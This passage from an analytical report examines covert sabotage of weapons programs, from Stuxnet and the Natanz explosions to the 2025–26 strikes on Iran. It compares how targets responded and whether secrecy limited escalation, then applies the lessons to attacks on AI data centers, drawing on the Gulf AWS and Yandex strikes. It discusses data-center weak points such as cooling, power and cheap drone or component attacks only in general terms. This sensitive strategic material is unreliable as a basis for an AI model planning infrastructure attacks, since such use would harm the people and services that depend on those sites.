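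Iran's parliament passed a law on enrichment and inspections days after Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in November. The law required the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, install about a thousand more advanced centrifuges and stop giving the IAEA extra access unless other countries eased sanctions within about two months. Lawmakers had drafted the bill before the killing, and its title gave lifting sanctions as its aim. The assassination probably sped up its passage without changing its contents much. Iran started making 20 percent uranium in January 2021.

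On April 11, 2021, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Kim Zetter, in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* (2021), cites an intelligence source who said that someone had smuggled a device into the plant and set it off remotely, destroying the main power supply and the emergency backup. A sudden loss of power can make spinning centrifuges shake themselves apart. American and Israeli sources told reporters that the Mossad was responsible. Iranian officials first denied any damage to the plant, then admitted some.

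News reports said the blackout had set Iran back nine months. But the sabotage also gave Iran a reason to replace its worst centrifuges with better ones. The damaged machines were old IR-1s, of which Natanz had about 6,000. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of IAEA inspections, told Zetter that Iran could do better by abandoning them and starting again in an empty corner of the hall. He estimated that 1,500 of the newer IR-2m centrifuges could do the same work, and that Iran could install them within six months if it had the parts.

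Two days after the blackout, Iran said it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, a level it had never reached, and it began within a week. Zetter reports that an Iranian official presented this as a response to the attack, but notes that Iran may also have wanted leverage. Talks on restoring the 2015 deal had just opened in Vienna. David Albright thinks Israel timed the attack to show the United States that it would not accept the old agreement. If he is right, Israel used this sabotage to oppose a diplomatic agreement, whereas Obama had used Stuxnet to give diplomacy more time.

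In June 2021 a drone attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. Iran moved the equipment to Isfahan, which had a tunnel complex.

### What the stockpile figures show

The table lists the attacks alongside the IAEA's quarterly figures for Iran's enriched uranium. The 2015 deal limited Iran to 3.67 percent enrichment and a stockpile of about 200 kilograms.

| Date | Highest level produced | Total enriched uranium (kg) | Enriched to 60 percent (kg) | What had just happened |
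| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2019 | 3.67 percent | about 170 | 0 | Iran began to drop the deal's limits, a year after the US exit |
| May 2020 | 4.5 percent | 1,572 | 0 | No known major sabotage |
| November 2020 | 4.5 percent | 2,443 | 0 | July explosion at Natanz |
| February 2021 | 20 percent | 2,968 | 0 | Fakhrizadeh's death and the December law |
| May 2021 | 60 percent | 3,241 | 2 | April blackout at Natanz |
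| August 2022 | 60 percent | 3,941 | 56 | Iran removed IAEA cameras in June |
| August 2023 | 60 percent | 3,796 | 122 | No known major sabotage of enrichment |
| October 2024 | 60 percent | 6,604 | 182 | Open exchanges of fire between Israel and Iran |
| May 2025 | 60 percent | 9,248 | 409 | IAEA board censure in November 2024 |
| June 13, 2025 | 60 percent | 9,875 | 441 | Israel began bombing that day |

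The totals from May 2021 onward are estimates because Iran had cut the IAEA's access. The total can fall when Iran feeds low-enriched uranium back into its centrifuges to make a smaller amount of richer material.

The blackout seems to have slowed enrichment for a while. Iran added 525 kilograms to its stock of enriched uranium between November 2020 and February 2021, but only 273 between February and May, which is consistent with the plant losing many of its centrifuges in April. However, this is weak evidence for a delay of nine months, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent during the same period.

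Much of Iran's nuclear expansion had causes other than sabotage. Its stock of enriched uranium grew about ninefold between May 2019 and May 2020, before the first of the Natanz explosions. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran kept to the nuclear deal's procedures until May 8, 2019, exactly a year after President Trump announced the American withdrawal, and then gave up its commitments one by one. Iran said it was responding to the return of sanctions, and the dates support this.

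Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew fastest in the last eight months before the war, when it rose by 259 kilograms. Iran had taken three and a half years to accumulate the first 182 kilograms. It sped up production after the IAEA's board censured it in November 2024, following a year in which Israel and Iran had attacked each other openly. Sabotage gave Iran the occasion to start 60 percent enrichment, but it does not explain the size of the stock that alarmed Israel in 2025.

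Inspections shrank over the same years. On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places a government has not declared as nuclear sites. It also stopped following a requirement to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board censured it again, Iran removed the agency's remaining cameras installed under the deal. The IAEA says it can never rebuild its lost record of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made. Until June 2025, inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and count the uranium there, so outsiders knew much more about Iran's uranium than about its spare centrifuges.

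### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran replied the same day that it would open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on June 13. Israel began bombing that morning, and the inspectors never went. The United States joined on June 22, and the fighting stopped on June 24.

Before the attack, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at three enrichment plants. The attack destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz, and the IAEA judged from satellite images that bombs had directly hit the underground halls there. At Fordow, a plant deep inside a mountain, the United States dropped twelve of its largest bunker-busting bombs, each weighing about 13.6 tonnes. Albright and Faragasso believe the bombs went in through a ventilation shaft and a weak point above the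 centrifuge hall. Israel and the United States also wrecked centrifuge workshops and the plant at Isfahan that turned natural uranium into gas for enrichment.

Albright and Faragasso concluded that the strikes had "effectively destroyed" Iran's centrifuge enrichment program. Stuxnet may have broken about 1,000 centrifuges over several months, so twelve days of bombing did far more damage. But Iran might still have had centrifuges it had built but not yet installed at Natanz or Fordow, the two analysts wrote, as well as its stocks of enriched uranium. The uranium enriched to 60 percent would matter most in any attempt to make a bomb. The analysts also saw no damage to the complex Iran was building inside the mountain near Natanz.

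Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on July 2. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps for inspectors to return, and Iran let them into several undamaged sites. United Nations sanctions resumed late that month. Britain, France and Germany had triggered their return in August, partly because Iran would not account for its uranium. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025), an Associated Press report, says Iran responded by halting the Cairo agreement. Iran formally ended the agreement on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information.

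### The war of 2026

In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26, with the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, advising on how to verify an agreement. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel, whose first campaign had ended eight months earlier, attacked Iran again.

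This war seems to have done less damage to nuclear sites, perhaps because less remained to destroy. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. Something also struck a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station. The war spread well beyond nuclear sites, and Iran hit data centers in the Gulf. The heaviest fighting wound down in April.

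For a few weeks a settlement seemed possible. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum setting out broad terms for ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) said that inspections would go ahead, but the only ones that did were visits to Bushehr. Reuters' *UN watchdog's board finds Iran in 'non-compliance' with its nuclear obligations* (2026) reported that in September the IAEA's board sent Iran's case to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) said that the board had put off this step several times since June 2025 to give Iran a chance to change course.

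The IAEA's report of November 13 shows how little outsiders now know about Iran's nuclear program. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) says that inspectors cannot verify the state or location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or of a further 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. They also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has or whether it is enriching. Before June 2025, they inspected Iranian sites almost daily. Grossi told the Associated Press in 2025 that the 60 percent stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them; by that estimate, a tenth of it could be enough for one.

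The material may still be at Isfahan. Grossi said in June that this was the "widespread impression", according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). But the IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it holds any uranium. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published the November report in Persian, pointed out that an inability to verify the stock does not prove that Iran has diverted it to weapons. No public evidence shows that Iran has built a bomb, but an inspection would be much more reassuring.

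Both sides have since hardened their positions. In mid-November President Trump suggested he did not need a deal with Iran. The State Department had offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes.

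### Did sabotage postpone the war or bring it closer?

The case that sabotage postponed the war is strongest for the years before 2015. Washington had brought Israel into Stuxnet partly to prevent an Israeli air strike. Israel came close to attacking in 2012 but held back, and the nuclear deal followed in 2015. Open bombing of the nuclear sites began only in 2025. If sabotage delayed an attack by even a year or two at the right moment, it may have made the deal possible.

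But sabotage does not account for the whole delay before air strikes. Between 2016 and 2018 the nuclear deal restrained Iran, and inspectors could confirm this. Israel also had military reasons to wait. It had no bomb of its own that could reliably reach Fordow, and Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, had a large stock of rockets aimed at Israeli cities. By June 2025 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defenses, and it had an American president willing to join in. These changes explain the timing of the war at least as well as any failure of sabotage.

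The opposing view is that sabotage led Iran to harden and hide its program until its enemies thought only bombing could stop it. Iran did move centrifuge work after the attacks of 2020 and 2021, and it started building inside a mountain. It also cut inspections under a law that passed partly because of Fakhrizadeh's killing. Each step made the program harder to monitor and gave Israel more reason to fear a secret one.

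The dates count against a strong version of this argument. By 2002 Iran had secretly put the main halls at Natanz more than 50 feet underground. It started Fordow in the early 2000s as a hidden plant for weapons-grade uranium, and it dug the Isfahan tunnels in about 2005. All of this came before the altered power supplies exploded in 2006. Reiter wrote in 2005 that Iran, Iraq and North Korea had learned from the raid on Osirak to scatter and conceal their plants. Eslami also says Iran built its underground sites for protection against American and Israeli strikes, and JNS's *Iran* (2026) reports his denial that Iran meant to conceal anything. That denial is hard to believe about Fordow, which Iran admitted to only after Western intelligence had found it. But burying a plant protects it from air strikes, and it did not stop the device that blacked out Natanz from the inside.

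The United States was negotiating with Iran before both attacks, so the governments that attacked still had an alternative to bombing. The talks might well have failed, since Washington wanted an end to enrichment and Tehran refused.

The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 probably did more than sabotage to bring the war closer. It removed the limits on Iran's stock of enriched uranium and, in the end, much of the inspection that had made those limits credible. Sabotage could still delay parts of the program by months, but the delays no longer helped governments reach an agreement, and in 2021 sabotage disrupted talks on a new one. Sabotage seems to have helped postpone the war while governments were using the time to negotiate. After they stopped, it achieved little and gave Iran a reason to enrich further.

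Bombing may have the same limitation. Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that a strike might persuade a country with a young nuclear program to give it up, but could push a country that already knew how to enrich uranium toward a weapon. She put Iran in the second group and thought it would need incentives not to build a weapon after an attack. Iran has now been bombed twice, and there is still no settlement that both governments accept. Whether she was right depends largely on what Iran does with its uranium enriched to 60 percent, which no inspector has seen since June 2025.

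## Whether secrecy kept the weapons cases from escalating

The table compares the main operations. The last column is a judgment, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the sabotage.

| Operation | Delay | Discovery | Target's response | Effect on the risk of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on German rocket engineers in Egypt, 1962–63 | Unclear; most stayed about two more years | Arrests exposed Israel in 1963 | Egypt kept hiring Germans | None visible |
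| Altered goods for the Soviet Union, from 1982 | Unknown | Never, by the American account | None known | None visible |
| Sabotage and killings against Iraq's reactor, 1979–80 | Some months | At once; sponsor only suspected | Iraq and France carried on | Did not prevent Israel's 1981 strike |
| Altered parts for Iran, to 2006 | Small | By 2006 | Iran complained and carried on | None visible |
| Seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, 2003 | Helped end the program | Within days | Libya disarmed | Lowered |
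| Fast16, about 2005 | Unknown | Public in 2026 | Unknown | None visible |
| Stuxnet, about 2007–10 | Disputed, from almost none to two years | 2010 | Iran played it down and probably retaliated in secret | May have postponed an Israeli strike |
| Attacks on North Korea's missiles, from 2014 | Disputed | Press reports in 2017 | Testing continued | None visible |
| Killings of Iranian scientists, 2007–20 | Unknown | At once; sponsor denied or silent | Less access for inspectors; probably a bombing in New Delhi | Probably raised |
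| Explosions at Natanz, 2020–21 | Months | At once | Enrichment to 60 percent; new sites underground | Probably raised |

No target answered with an open military attack on the sponsor. Iran seems to have retaliated, but with cyberattacks and a bombing that it could deny. Secrecy may have kept the targets from retaliating openly, but it gave the sponsors no reason to settle for a short delay, and Israel later bombed both Iraq and Iran.

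### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rival governments often know about each other's covert military action and choose to say nothing. He calls this collusion, but a review in Lawfare explains that he mostly means cooperation that nobody negotiates. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. The American government knew but kept quiet because publicity could have led to demands for a wider war.

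H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* describes how secrecy can limit a war, both by hiding the fighting from hawkish members of the public who might demand escalation and by signaling to the rival that the intervention will stay limited. The rival can send a similar signal by staying silent. According to the Hudson Institute's review of the book, *Secret Wars*, a government that detects an intervention but does not use it for propaganda avoids committing itself to defeating it.

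Iran played down Stuxnet instead of threatening war, which partly fits Carson's theory. But Iran had other reasons to say little, since a full account would have embarrassed its security services and shown the attackers how well the malware had worked. Carson says his theory is not a "master cause" of all wartime secrecy.

Sabotage also differs from most of his cases, which are great-power interventions in foreign wars such as those in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. A government can ignore foreign pilots over Korea without giving up much at home, but ignoring sabotage of its own weapons program may invite more. Silence is also difficult to maintain when the sponsor's officials talk to reporters, as American officials did about Stuxnet. Iran still did not attack the United States openly after those reports, so publicity does not always force a government to retaliate openly.

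### Denials that nobody believes

Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that denials can be useful even if everyone sees through them. They distinguish between whether people can tell who sponsored an operation and whether the sponsor admits it. American definitions of covert action usually require the sponsor to be neither apparent nor acknowledged. In many operations that people regard as successful, the sponsor was apparent but did not acknowledge its role.

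In 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's involvement, from "deniable" ones, in which the government could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations despite some evidence. Britain's operation against Egyptian forces in Yemen was so visible that President Nasser sent its organizers a Christmas card.

When an attacker publicly admits what the target had only suspected, other governments and the target's own citizens see a challenge and expect the target to answer it. Without an admission, the target can claim to be unsure who was responsible, or investigate until interest fades. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich say the lack of acknowledgment helped prevent a crisis between Washington and Moscow.

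Israel's bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 is the nearest weapons case. Israel did not acknowledge the strike at the time, and Syria did not retaliate. Cormac and Aldrich say Israel also wanted to show its resolve to Iran, which would work only if Iran disbelieved Israel's denials. The strike suggests a government can destroy a building from the air and still leave its enemy a way to avoid war. But Syria was much weaker than Israel and had its own reason to hide a reactor, so it might have stayed quiet even if Israel had acknowledged the strike.

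An implausible denial can also go wrong. In the 1960s, British raids against Indonesia failed to deter as intended because communication within the Indonesian army was poor. Cormac and Aldrich warn that constant rumors of plots may raise the general risk of conflict, and that implausibly denied operations are harder to control. A government that has suffered several sabotage attacks might easily mistake an industrial fire for another attack.

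### Public support for retaliation

If cyberattacks provoke less anger than bombs, malware should be a safer means of sabotage. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this with survey experiments in 2019. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper on the same question, they found that people were less likely to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects. Good Authority, a political science website, published figures from an experiment of this kind, in which respondents considered a hypothetical attack that killed thousands of Americans.

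| Means of attack | Support for retaliating with air strikes |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | 42 percent |
| Conventional attack | 55 percent |
| Nuclear attack | 62 percent |

The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is substantial, but two in five respondents still supported bombing in response to a cyberattack. A government could not count on its rival's citizens to stay calm if malware killed many people.

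Doubt about who was responsible may explain part of the gap. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people who chose between responses to hypothetical attacks on the United States. In one example, intelligence agencies were 70 percent certain that China was behind one attack and 40 percent certain that Britain was behind another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. If people favor restraint because they assume nobody can identify a hacker, a convincing public attribution could remove much of that restraint.

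Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, varied several features of a hypothetical cyberattack at once and found that Americans supported retaliation in kind. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, an account of the experiment, adds that people chose harsher responses when the attack killed someone, and that they treated billions of dollars in economic damage about as seriously as several deaths. Sabotage that destroys very expensive equipment could therefore bring strong demands for retaliation even if nobody dies.

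These experiments are a poor guide to why Iran or North Korea held back, because those countries' leaders do not answer to voters. They are a better guide to how Americans might respond to an attack on the United States, though a president may know more than the public about who was responsible and how much harm a war would do.

### Speed, intensity and control

*Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* summarizes research showing that actual cyberattacks have not caused the deaths and destruction early writers predicted, and typically do not lead to escalation. One reason may be that most have achieved too little to justify a war. According to an article in War on the Rocks, scholars who doubt the danger rely partly on the limited impact of the cyber weapons states have used so far. If so, escalation might become more likely once the weapons improve.

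Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, explains why their impact has been limited. A covert cyber operation depends on secretly using flaws in somebody else's system. The attackers need time to learn how the system works, and they risk discovery as they gain more access to it. They also cannot be sure how it will react. Maschmeyer concludes that they face a trade-off between three things:

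- speed, the time from starting the operation to producing an effect;
- intensity, meaning how severe the damage is and how many targets it reaches;
- control over the target system and over what happens to it.

Improving one tends to worsen the other two, and attackers who improve two tend to lose even more of the third.

Maschmeyer's main evidence comes from five operations against Ukraine that researchers attribute to hackers sponsored by Russia. In 2015, after 19 months of work, hackers cut power to 230,000 people for up to six hours, until staff restored it by switching to manual control. A second attack on the grid, in 2016, took 31 months of work. The malware could in theory damage equipment, but the hackers made a basic addressing error, and power was back within 75 minutes. NotPetya, in 2017, took only six months. It spread by itself, destroyed data and measurably reduced Ukraine's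 economic output, but it also caused damage far beyond its intended targets. It was the only one of the five that he credits with a significant strategic effect.

NotPetya is his clearest example, because the hackers gained speed and scale by giving up control. The 2016 attack is weaker evidence, since hackers can make careless mistakes however they balance speed and intensity. Stuxnet fits the pattern better. Its developers spent about five years on a precise attack and lost secrecy after letting a later version spread by itself.

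*Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey 2022) disputes the conclusion that these trade-offs leave cyber operations with little practical use and says that Maschmeyer overlooked several factors. Maschmeyer's reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), says that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but that they work less well as the goal becomes more important and urgent. A government that suddenly learns that a rival is close to a dangerous weapon may not have years to prepare a precise attack, and a rushed one could fail or spread out of control.

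AI could weaken the trade-off. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes the modest record of cyber operations to unpredictable effects, cumbersome secrecy rules and a shortage of experts. He expects AI agents to help most with the shortage. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) estimates that a sophisticated attack requires months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, and warns that fully automated attacks would leave people less able to de-escalate. Faster attacks would make urgent sabotage more practical, but they would give the target less time to work out whether the damage was deliberate and limited.

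### The conflict between secrecy and deterrence

Secrecy helps a state carry out sabotage but makes it harder to deter a rival by threatening sabotage. The rival cannot fear an ability it does not know about, but if the state demonstrates the ability, the rival can look for the flaw and fix it. Green and Long examine this problem for secret military capabilities in peacetime in *Conceal or Reveal?* and conclude that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if the state may be able to duplicate it and the rival is unlikely to be able to develop a countermeasure.

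A rough calculation shows why countermeasures matter. Suppose a secret attack would delay a rival's program by one year, and persuading the rival to stop would delay it by five. If the attack would have a 20 percent chance of working after the state revealed it, revealing it produces a longer expected delay when the chance of persuading the rival is above about 17 percent. If the attack would still have an 80 percent chance of working, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. But if the rival would restart soon and persuasion gained only a year and a half, the threshold in the 20 percent case rises to about 62 percent. The calculation leaves out the risk of war, which could favor either revealing the attack or keeping it secret.

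In a crisis, a state might reveal a secret capability as an alternative to military action, to reduce the risk in a dangerous standoff, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield, according to CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate a further drawback of revealing a capability, which is that the technology may spread as other states copy what they see.

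A state can sometimes avoid the conflict by telling only the target, or by showing what it knows but not how it learned it. The British told Libya privately about the seized centrifuge parts and used the evidence to press for more disclosure. This worked partly because Libya could not undo the seizure. A government that showed its rival a way into a computer network would usually lose that access, because the rival could fix the fault that allowed it.

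An attacker could rely on its reputation to deter other programs. After 2010 every government knew that a sophisticated attacker could get malware into a guarded enrichment plant, even if nobody knew where the next flaw would be. But Iran, which had experienced such an attack, kept enriching. It had already recovered from sabotage, and the attackers had not clearly promised to stop if it stopped enriching. A general fear of sabotage may deter a state that expects to lose its whole investment, but Iran expected to lose some centrifuges and replace them.

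The MAIM proposal has the same problem, even if its supporters are right that a threat to sabotage AI projects could deter without attribution. The threat would deter a rival only if it believed in advance that its project was vulnerable, and that belief would give it a strong reason to look for the vulnerability.

### Which cases are missing

The table contains only operations that somebody discovered or revealed. A historian cannot count a faulty part that engineers threw away without suspecting sabotage. According to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2018), Carson's book shows that other major powers almost always detect covert interventions, but sabotage can be much easier to hide than an air force. Fast16 stayed out of public view for about two decades, and Cormac and Aldrich note that some operations are surely still secret.

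The table leaves out attacks that are still secret, and these could make covert attacks look better or worse. If some succeeded without the target noticing, the target had no reason to retaliate, and secrecy prevents escalation better than the table suggests. But many may have remained secret because they had little effect, in which case the average operation caused less delay than the ones we know about.

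The choice of targets is a bigger problem for applying these cases to AI. Egypt, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria had no nuclear weapons, and each was much weaker than the United States or Israel. They may have held back because they feared losing a war, whether or not the attacker stayed hidden. Only the Soviet Union and North Korea had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union may never have detected the altered goods, and North Korea may not have known which of its missile failures were sabotage, if any were. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to an attack it recognized.

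Even if both targets had recognized the attacks and chosen not to escalate, two cases would be too few to show that such attacks rarely escalate. If each attack had a 50 percent chance of escalating, neither would escalate a quarter of the time.

Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, avoid part of this selection problem by counting both the attacks that governments carried out between 1941 and 2000 and those they seriously considered. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking another state's nuclear program when they felt highly threatened: when they had fought that state before, when it was very autocratic, or when its foreign policy interests were far from their own. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

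This makes it hard to assume that fear of war would prevent an attack on an AI project. A government that expected a rival's project to threaten its survival might accept very large losses to stop it. But the journal version of *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) makes clear that the study examined when states attack nuclear facilities in states without nuclear weapons. Iraq, for example, could not have destroyed Israel in retaliation in 1981. The study cannot show that governments would be equally willing to attack a country that could destroy their cities.

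### Rivals with nuclear weapons

Carson's research is somewhat reassuring about nuclear rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons when their pilots fought each other over Korea, and they kept that fighting limited. Both had strong reasons to ignore incidents that might have started a larger war. The United States and China would have similar reasons to keep quiet about sabotage.

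Neither superpower was bombing the other's territory in Korea, however, and there is no comparable record for cyberattacks. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that no two nuclear-armed peers have used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and advises against expecting such operations to provide a safe way out of one. A participant in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a discussion of new research on the subject, says that there is still little data on cyber and nuclear risks together, and that scholars have to draw on what they know about ordinary cyberattacks.

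A nuclear power could also misread an attack meant to be limited. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a state might wrongly conclude that an enemy was attacking its nuclear forces. The state could mistake spying for preparation to disable them, or malware could spread by accident from other military systems to nuclear ones. Secrecy makes both errors more likely, because the attacker cannot explain what the malware was for without admitting responsibility.

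*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied a related danger in a war game with 580 players. Confidence in their own cyber access encouraged players to attack the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than fear that their own nuclear systems were vulnerable to hackers, which did not push players into using nuclear weapons immediately. Players in a game do not face real deaths, so their choices are only suggestive. But keeping capabilities secret could plausibly cause overconfidence. If each government knows about its own hidden access but not its rival's, both may expect to win a confrontation and refuse to back down.

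## What an attack on an AI data center would achieve

Nobody has publicly confirmed a covert attack on an AI training run. The best evidence about what an attack would do comes from two wars in 2026, in which Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf and Ukraine struck those of the Russian technology company Yandex.

### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, lost power, and water damage from putting out the fires. Haranas (2026) writes in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked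 Amazon for supporting the American military.

The first estimates of the repair time were far too short. Morocco World News reported that full restoration would take at least a day. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by March 3 AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery. A second part of the Bahrain operation failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On September 15 AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

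Server damage may have been a small part of the problem. *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (Centrum.cz, 2026) reports that an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider listed 14 server racks out of action and five more affected in one directly hit building. If this second-hand account is right, AWS spent most of its time on the structure, power supply, cooling and water damage. Further attacks on Bahrain interrupted the work.

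Cloud companies protect customers against local accidents by grouping nearby data centers into zones that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this arrangement failed when the March strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once. Customers with copies elsewhere did much better. AWS said most of them had resumed operations in other regions, and Centrum.cz reports that the delivery and ride-hailing company Careem moved overnight and announced full service the next day. An AI developer could also protect a model's weights by keeping copies elsewhere, but it would need spare chips at another site to continue training.

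Iran later threatened a larger target, the $30 billion Stargate data center in the UAE. It did not carry out the threat, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Stargate is meant to be part of a 5-gigawatt campus with OpenAI as its first tenant. By September OpenAI had still not signed a lease, according to unnamed people quoted in *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. The strikes and the threat may have contributed to the delay, but the wider war would give any tenant reason to wait.

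EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found no broad work stoppages on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf, despite much higher insurance costs. The UAE has considered spreading the campus across the country, putting data centers underground and placing drone defenses beside them. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament renewed the threats and said Iran was creating an authority to punish countries that helped AI companies Iran considered complicit in attacks on it.

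These were open wartime attacks on cloud services such as banking apps, not on AI training. They are good evidence of how long a damaged data center can take to repair, but they provide little evidence about whether a rival could secretly slow an AI project or how a government at peace would respond.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

The Yandex attacks came closer to AI training. On October 8, 2026, Ukrainian drones started a fire that completely shut down a Yandex data center in Sasovo, which housed two of the three supercomputers the company used to develop its AI model. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* that drones partly disabled a second site and shut down a third over the next few days.

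The third supercomputer was at the last site, according to the science news outlet T-invariant, as cited in UA.NEWS's *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Yandex has not disclosed the condition of any of the three. T-invariant attributes the damage to the buildings' use of outside air for cooling, which carried soot into the servers and caused short circuits. It estimated that cleaning the servers could take up to six months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips would take years because of sanctions (UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026)).

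UA.NEWS's claim that the strikes set Russian AI back by years warrants caution. The outlet is Ukrainian, and the best known of the three supercomputers had already fallen from 19th place in the world rankings to somewhere between 101st and 200th. But the point about sanctions is plausible, and it would apply to China too. American export controls would make it harder for a Chinese developer than for an American one to replace destroyed chips, so the same attack could delay the Chinese developer longer.

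President Volodymyr Zelensky called the second strike "our tit-for-tat response", because Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers for a month (*Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026)). The two countries were already fighting an all-out war, so the exchange cannot show whether an attack on a data center would start one.

### What an attacker could disrupt

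*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most alarming estimates for American sites. The brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. In November 2024 they toured a data center, which they valued at $2 billion, with former special forces operators. One of the operators thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When the brothers asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, he said, "A year? Six months at least."

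Outsiders cannot check this because the sources are anonymous, the report blacks out the component and the method, and the repair time is one man's estimate for one building. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* repeats another of the brothers' claims, also based on unnamed sources, that someone had already attacked a component at a leading American company's AI data center and would have closed it for months if the attack had succeeded. The long outages in the Gulf make the repair times believable, but they are not evidence of what an attack would cost. Harris and Harris add that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack, and that emergency government powers could considerably shorten the wait for parts.

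Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) uses public sources to describe how vulnerable these sites are. Losing the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster of chips offline. A frontier data center also concentrates enormous value in one place and is impossible to hide. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories estimate that one Amazon site in Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic, runs the equivalent of 471,000 high-end chips and draws 751 megawatts. Brookings considers reinforced buildings, underground halls and air defenses expensive, and doubts that they would reliably stop a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the site.

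The table gives rough judgments for each part of an AI project, based on these sources and on the weapons cases.

| What is disrupted | Would the developer notice? | Likely time to repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Perhaps never, if the change is small | Hours to restore a clean copy, but weeks or months to repeat the training |
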